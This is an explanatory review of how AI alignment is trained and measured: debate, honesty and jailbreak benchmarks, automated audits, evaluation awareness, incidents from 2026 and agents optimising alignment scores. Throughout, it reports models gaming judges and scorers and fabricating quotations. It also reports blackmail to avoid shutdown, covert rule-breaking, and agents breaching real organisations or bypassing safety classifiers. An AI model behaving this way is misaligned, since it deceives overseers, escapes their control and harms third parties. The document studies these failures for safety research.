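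| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, though that is only 2 points of accuracy. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. With the judge alone, it later fell as the model found ways to win approval, such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, the model was doing this in about 90% of its answers. On a task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't collapse is more useful than its small lead suggests.

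The critic also used tactics that could fool the judge. In early trials it wrote very long criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then it quibbled about how problems were worded, and it made up quotations when facing a deliberately weakened judge. It did this despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

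In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge.

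Debate may help human judges more than model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, human accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

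The human result is encouraging, but random guessing would get 50%. By the arithmetic for noisy judges, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on both true and false statements has $t - f$ of only about 0.15. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%, roughly doubling $t - f$ to 0.31. But a model trained to win debates might find errors that the judges share, and voting can't remove those.

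### Breaking a judgement into parts

Task decomposition is meant for work that is too large for anyone to judge as a whole. A person or model splits the work into smaller questions, judges answer them, and a rule combines their answers. Debate can also use decomposition, by having the debaters argue about one disputed part.

Debate can fail even when the question is precisely defined. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a false claim into parts so that one part is wrong but nobody can find it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. The honest debater then knows that at least one of the thousand claims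 is false, but can't show the judge which.

The paper's solution lets the second debater assign probabilities to the parts instead of having to solve them. The result is theoretical, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that there is still little experimental evidence for such methods of supervising more capable AI.

When a question in alignment research is broken into parts, the parts may also be fuzzy. For example, an overall safety assessment involves judging whether results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a new one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Even if people judge every part well, combining the answers is hard when the evidence is correlated.

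### Treating alignment as generalisation

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to make the gap between proxy and target measurable. They suggest replacing one broad proxy with many specific requirements. Developers would train the model on some requirements and test it on others it had never seen.

Each requirement has a loss $\ell$ (a measure of how badly the model does), a distribution of situations $D$ and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. If $T$ is the distribution from which developers draw requirements, the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises the chance of violating a randomly drawn one:

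$$P_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim T}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\ell(h,x) > \tau\,\right]$$

A self-driving car might be required to drive much like a person on ordinary roads and, separately, to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Once the car meets the first threshold, imitating people even better adds nothing to its score and can't make up for collisions. Under the same rule, including a number and a comparison would not make up for the dishonesty in the misleading progress report.

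Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is needed. For losses between 0 and 1, developers can draw

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \text{ requirements and } k = \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \text{ cases for each,}$$

rounding both up, and accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. A model that violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements by more than $\gamma$ then has at most a probability $\delta$ of passing. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this takes 600 requirements and 35 cases each, or 21,000 cases in total. This is affordable with a model judge, but at $100 of an expert's time per case it would cost $2.1 million.

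The guarantee applies only to requirements that resemble the ones in the collection. A danger nobody thought of has no chance of being drawn, and the 1% of requirements that the model may still violate could include the most serious one. If developers use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements for the next test. The theorem covers only the testing of a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that how many requirements a model must train on before it will meet unseen ones is still an open question.

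The proposal also assumes that someone can measure the loss for each requirement correctly. Yang and colleagues' results show how this can fail when the same biased judge measures all of them. Their medical benchmark had new prompts and criteria written by doctors, so in effect it tested the model on unseen requirements. The model's scores on these kept rising under the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but fell under the stronger judge. The model had generalised, but part of what carried over was how to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini.

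Kenton and colleagues similarly found that the difference in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with a model judge than with an answer key. They don't know why, but it may be because a trick that fools the judge works just as well on new problems. So a small gap between training and test scores isn't enough, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the same about their own measure.

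Testing on unseen requirements is still a good way to catch a model that has learned to satisfy particular criteria without doing what they were meant to encourage. It would work best if different judges scored the training and test requirements, and if experts gave at least some of the verdicts. But the test bases a guarantee on a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate, so it can't provide sound judgement on tasks where all the available judges are wrong in the same way.

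### Which fuzzy tasks training can now improve

These methods can train models to follow instructions, use a suitable tone, and give useful answers to medical and scientific questions. People or models can recognise many good answers on these tasks, especially when they have a reference answer or specific criteria. The evidence that the methods work is strongest for moderate amounts of training. With more training, a model may improve mainly at whatever its judge overrates.

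A trained model inherits the judge's tastes, the omissions in the rubric and the limits of what the judge could see. Developers can sometimes fix the last of these easily. A judge with access to the log can check whether a model ran its experiment on all five datasets, and a rule that gives zero for concealing the answer can then train the model to be honest about it. It is much harder to train a model to be honest about whether its experiment supports its conclusion, because the judge would also have to assess whether it does.

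Yang and colleagues noticed the decline in quality because they could compare the training judge with a stronger one. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as the second judge. It can ask human experts, but only about work they judge well.

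## How alignment is measured, and what the scores miss

A developer that has trained a model on a judge's scores needs other evidence of whether the model became more aligned. Researchers get it from fixed sets of test questions, from audits in which another model acts out a situation, and from experiments where they already know the right answer. All of these produce numbers, but drawing a conclusion about alignment from them requires an assumption that the test doesn't check.

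### Fixed questions about honesty and misuse

Counting a model's false statements mostly measures what it knows. A model that gives the wrong population for a town may simply never have learned the right one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise:

1. They give the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement that an awkward fact would spoil.
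2. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about it.
3. A judge model extracts the claim made in each answer, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private to detect overfitting. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic result agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

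Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). The way MASK computes honesty may explain part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model can't lie about something on which it has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If one has beliefs in 60% of cases and the other in 90%, they score 70% and 55%. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering evasively.

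Treating the score as a measure of honesty assumes that the neutral answers reveal what the model believes, and that it would behave similarly under the pressures of real use. The first assumption has some support. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. But MASK covers only false statements, so the misleading progress report in the previous section, which contained none, would pass.

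Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, test whether attackers can get a model to help with something harmful. They collected 510 harmful requests, and measure the *attack success rate* for a request $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are prompts designed to get past the model's refusal, $f(x_i)$ is its answer, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer does what the request asked for. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well across the board, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

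With earlier scoring methods, a seemingly minor choice, how much text the model wrote, could change the success rate by up to 30%. Attackers and defenders both have a reason to exploit the classifier, so Mazeika and colleagues check candidate classifiers on awkward cases, such as an answer that refuses and then complies. They reserve 410 of the requests for final testing.

A low attack success rate is evidence of safety only if the attacks resemble those that real users will try. It can also mislead if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Because a model that refused everything would score perfectly, developers also have to count refusals of harmless requests. Even a very good result is only weak evidence against scheming, since a model can refuse to help criminals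 while pursuing a hidden objective.

### Audits in which one model tests another

A fixed benchmark can't follow up on a suspicious answer. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool for automated auditing, lets a model do this over a long conversation. An audit works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. In one example, an AI financial adviser finds a file saying that it will be updated the next day to recommend high-risk investments to every client.
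2. An auditor model plays the user, writes the target model's instructions, and makes up the results when the target uses a tool. It can rewind the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model picks out notable passages, summarises the transcript, and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the description.

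In the first published comparison, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 situations. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, producing 2,775 sets of scores for each target model. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs developed a version called *Inspect Petri* with the UK's AI Security Institute.

The judges are noisy and sometimes biased. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. The test situations can also be misleading. Some models reported a company to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless. Anthropic suggests they were playing a part in what looked like a story about a scandal.

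Average scores depend on which situations are tested, so Anthropic says they are useful for comparing models but rarely meaningful in absolute terms. A model with half the score of another isn't necessarily half as dangerous. Even comparing models assumes that they behave in simulated situations as they would in real ones, and that the judge detects bad behaviour. In a post about automated alignment research, Anthropic describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

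### Experiments where researchers know the answer

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it, then asked four teams to discover its objective. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its parameters and training data.

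Anthropic later gave a similar task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents did so in 42%. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which reports were right.

These experiments give auditors a definite score for their own performance, which ordinary alignment research lacks. The score is fair only if the test also includes models without a planted flaw, because otherwise an auditor that always reported a hidden objective would look excellent. To conclude from the score that an auditor would find natural flaws, we also have to assume that they are about as easy to find as planted ones. That seems doubtful for a flaw nobody chose, and more doubtful for one the model is trying to hide.

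Researchers can also withhold answers they already have during training, then use them to score the result. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. The small model labelled some questions, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a larger model on those labels. Because they had the correct labels, they could measure how much more accurate the larger model was than the small one.

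Their measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy with weak labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student gets 80% after training on correct labels. If a new method of training on the teacher's labels brings the student to 75%, its PGR is $(75-60)/(80-60) = 0.75$. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

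PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If researchers estimate the student's 75% from 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. That makes the PGR uncertain by about 0.07 when the gap is 20 points and 0.34 when it is 4.

Burns and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the task. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, their best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap by encouraging the student to trust its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the teacher. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Predicting preferences is the fuzzier task and closer to everyday alignment training, so the 80% figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

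A high PGR is good news for alignment only if a weak model's mistakes resemble the mistakes people will make when they supervise more capable systems. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. Future models may be so good at predicting human judgement that they imitate its errors, and today's large models may already have learned about the test tasks from human text. PGR also measures whether training can draw out an ability, so a scheming model could get a PGR of 1 if answering every question correctly served its purpose.

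### The case for relying on metrics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote both MASK and HarmBench, thinks safety research needs metrics to make progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which began as his idea, argues that benchmarks give developers something to compete on, show how well current models do, and influence where money and effort go. Without benchmarks, researchers choose problems by verbal argument, which *Safetywashing* considers a poor guide.

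The paper's example is robustness, which is how well a model copes with inputs designed to make it fail. People have made similar arguments for working on every kind of robustness. But more capable models did much better on ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and no better at resisting jailbreaks. The arguments alone would not have shown that only the jailbreak problem was likely to persist. The paper concludes that empirical measurement should replace much of the theoretical work on alignment.

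This is a good argument for measuring whatever researchers can. It doesn't help much with behaviour that can't safely be observed. Researchers who chose only problems with a metric would neglect the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

Leike is optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* because alignment test results improved during 2025. Early that year, he was worried enough about reinforcement learning to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Models trained heavily with it were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and most would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. By the end of the year, audit results were much better. Anthropic had added some example answers, training prompts and reward-model data to discourage agents from acting against their operators, and this behaviour fell to almost zero in its tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

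That shows developers can change a measured behaviour quickly once they decide to. It is weaker evidence about behaviour they didn't target, since they may have taught the model to handle situations that resemble the tests. Leike also points to fixed benchmarks and users' impressions, which are harder to explain that way. He says alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, improving a score would be more like optimising for a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

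An Anthropic researcher makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which describes most current models as pretty well aligned. So people who agree about the present scores can disagree about how much we can infer from them about more capable systems.

### Audit scores from one generation to the next

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic audited its own models and OpenAI's and found concerning behaviour in all of them, though none was egregiously misaligned. That October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best in the Petri comparison, and they helped with misuse half as often as earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) then ranked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 highest and reported meaningful improvement over older models on most dimensions. Grok 4 was an exception, as it often did things nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned.

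The trend has mostly continued, though not with every release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview improved on essentially all of the safety measures. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), reports that its successor, Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and about as well as Opus 4.8. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as the company's most aligned to date on the automated audit.

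We can't join these results into a single curve because Anthropic has changed the situations, auditors and judges over time, and the scores are meaningful only relative to other models in the same comparison. Still, the improvement within each comparison is large and involves more than one company, so it is unlikely to be an accident of scoring.

A bigger concern is that the audit has become a target. Leike says it has been useful in guiding Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment, which means researchers keep training changes that improve the audit's results. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that there was little significant risk from contamination or Goodhart's law. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that many of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model they evaluate. Their agreement may therefore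 reflect shared assumptions.

Opus 5 also shows how much a single ranking can leave out. It had a record audit result, but Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. It also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Greenblatt had complained of overselling in Opus 4.5, which also led its audit.

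### Whether safety benchmarks mostly track capability

A rising safety score might only mean that models are becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety, and they tested how many benchmarks allow it.

They began with the scores of several dozen models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among the 26 chat models.

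They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading questions used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
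| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
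| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The researchers conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. More capable models did better on tests of what they know about ethics, but worse on some tests of how they tend to behave. The researchers warn against treating this pattern as a general rule. With only 26 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points, or more if related models tend to behave alike. The strong correlations are therefore convincing, but the one for GCG attacks is consistent with no relationship.

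Calibration tests show how a score can mix safety with capability. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always assigns 85% is miscalibrated by 10 points, yet its score is much better, at 0.0575. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

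A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. Accident rates, for example, measure driving safety even though skilled drivers have fewer accidents. But the correlation does show that a score can improve without any work on safety, which weakens claims of progress by companies that advertise such scores. It also weakens one assumption behind the argument that alignment falls behind, because improving capability seems to help with these forms of alignment.

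MASK, a different benchmark from an overlapping team, partly replicated this result eight months later. Accuracy again rose with computing power while honesty did not. But neither study shows that dishonesty or flattery *must* grow with capability. In the first Petri comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 encouraged users' delusions far less than other models did. Anthropic describes encouraging delusions as an extreme form of flattery. The correlations describe the models developers had produced at the time, and developers can choose to work on something else.

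### Models that recognise the test

A model can also score well because it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this evaluation awareness in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of cases showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that a model's belief that it was being tested made it less likely to take covert actions.

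A simple formula shows how much of an improvement awareness could explain. If a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$m = a\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a constant rate when it doesn't. If its measured rate of misbehaviour is 13% when it recognises 2% of tests, the rate falls only to about 10.5% when it recognises 20.6%. To bring the rate down to 0.4%, the model would have to recognise about 97% of tests. So the amount of test awareness that models state in their reasoning can't explain a fall as large as the one in o3. Unstated awareness could explain it, but reading the models' reasoning wouldn't reveal that awareness.

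Researchers have therefore tried to make the tests harder to recognise. Petri's tests had some obvious giveaways, such as simulated users who wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real ones, and some messages dated before the target model's training ended. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back for revision. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

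Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, which is some evidence that awareness of being tested had not been hiding much misbehaviour. Leike believes this too. He reports that Anthropic found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and that the model became both less aware and less misaligned after the dataset was removed. But the changes to Petri also made opportunities for misbehaviour harder to notice, and some models missed them. The results don't distinguish a model that misses a chance to cheat from one that notices it and declines.

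A more direct check is to show a judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which looks more realistic. A judge that can't tell them apart should choose the audit about half the time. In later work from Anthropic, this *realism win rate* for audits of cheating on programming tasks rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that revising the auditor's messages and running audits inside real coding software can together triple the win rate.

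The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a version of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Four leading models did little better than chance when asked to tell the simulated transcripts from real ones.

The measure of realism also has validity problems. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that judges tend to favour whichever transcript they see last, and that the win rate makes audits look more realistic than the same judges' separate ratings do. For one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 28 to 45 percentage points. Measures of awareness can also disagree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, while the Petri data suggested the opposite.

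Better simulation can remove clumsy dialogue and implausible tools, but it can't remove every sign that a model is being tested. Anthropic points out that many scenarios have to give a model unusual power or access to secrets, because those are what the audit is about. If a scenario gives the model a serious opportunity to seize power, that opportunity may be the clearest sign of a test.

### What happened outside the tests in 2026

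In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated independently, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

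If METR is right, the pursuit of a score led to the harm, and the agents' interest in the scorer made the test a less trustworthy measurement. The incident also differed from a standard audit, in which one auditor talks to one target. Such an audit could show that every agent behaves well in isolation and still miss what hundreds of them do when they can communicate.

In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anadolu Agency reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic disclosed the incidents at the end of July, about seven weeks after publishing the system card that placed Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models on alignment.

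These cases are hard to interpret as evidence about alignment. An agent told to attack a practice target may mistake a real system for part of the exercise. If so, believing it is in a test makes its behaviour worse, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they think they are being tested. But a model that oversteps its limits whenever it thinks nothing is real is still dangerous, because it can be wrong about that.

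The audits are also too small to detect very rare behaviour. While monitoring Opus 5 inside the company, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at completing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or 100 in every million. Petri 2.0 produces 362 transcripts per model. Even if none of them showed a problem, the failure rate in similar situations could still be as high as about 0.8%. Researchers would need around 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens 0.01% of the time. Petri partly compensates by choosing situations where misbehaviour is more likely, but monitoring actual use can catch problems that nobody thought to simulate.

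Tests aimed at a specific danger can show newer models getting worse. TNW reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase could reflect skill rather than a greater tendency to overstep, because a more capable model may finish attacks that a weaker one would only attempt. Measuring the rate of attempted attacks would better separate the two.

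At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In this case, measuring alignment worked as intended. The property was also comparatively easy to score, because developers can define an agent's permissions in advance and check its actions against them without working out its motives.

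A failed test is often more informative than a passed one. In the earlier example, a scheming system fails each of the ten studies half the time, and one pass lowered the probability of scheming only from 50% to 33%. One failure would raise it from 50% to 91%, even if safe systems also failed 5% of the time.

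## Experiments in which AI agents optimised alignment scores

If alignment scores are good enough, a research loop that optimises them should make models more aligned. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme tested this twice in 2026 using automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments by themselves. Agents can repeat the loop hundreds of times in a few days, which also gives weaknesses in a score more chances to appear.

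### Nine agents and one score

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the weak-to-strong problem, which is to train a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable labels. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR).

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI's original weak-to-strong study recovered little of the performance gap on this kind of task.

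Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in a separate computing environment, from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. Each agent trained a student, used it to predict the test answers, and sent the predictions to a scoring server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked. They also shared code and posted findings on a forum.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days the agents reached 0.97, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, who could invent new methods, had the researchers' code to start from and put in far more hours. But the difference in PGR is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

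One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied on the fact that a good judge comparing two answers should prefer the same one whichever order it sees them in. After some ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the method tried small random changes to the student's parameters and moved towards those that made its verdicts more confident and less dependent on order. This step needs no correct labels. The step helps when the student's most consistent judgement is also the right one, but a consistent mistake would pass the same check.

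The agents did best when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. Without different directions, they soon converged on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow also made them less effective, because they were then less likely to run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

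### What carried over from the first study

The agents never saw the test labels, but they received a score for every submission and could keep whichever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 result is therefore probably somewhat too high, and results on other tasks are better evidence.

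The researchers took two of the agents' ideas and applied them to judging whether mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best idea achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. That idea relied heavily on what the student could already judge without training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

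Wen and colleagues also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method compared the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, estimated which labels were wrong, and trained on corrected ones. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In production, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that having the model choose A or B without reasoning first was too simple a way to ask for its preferences.

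The method that failed in production had a PGR of 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97, according to Wen and colleagues. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both describe it as the best method. The trial shows that a good score on small models doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one, but it doesn't show that the 0.97 method would have failed too.

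### Hacks nobody had predicted

The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without the teacher's help. Others re-ran training with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or used the server's scores to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

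Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still hacked.

More worryingly, some hacks also passed the usual check for overfitting. Wen and colleagues had included test data that was harder or came from different sources, but in mathematics and code this data contained the same giveaway patterns. They therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets and using several datasets during the search itself.

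### Ten failures with public benchmarks

The second study, published in August 2026, followed much of this advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

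For benchmark $b$, the *headroom closed* is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method covers. The overall score $S$ is the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each benchmark, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is only 32%. If the method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

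| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
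| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Gaining power covertly or harmfully | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The sycophancy score is low partly because it is a geometric mean across three benchmarks, which one weak result can pull down sharply. The best method closed about 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies less than 10% on the third.

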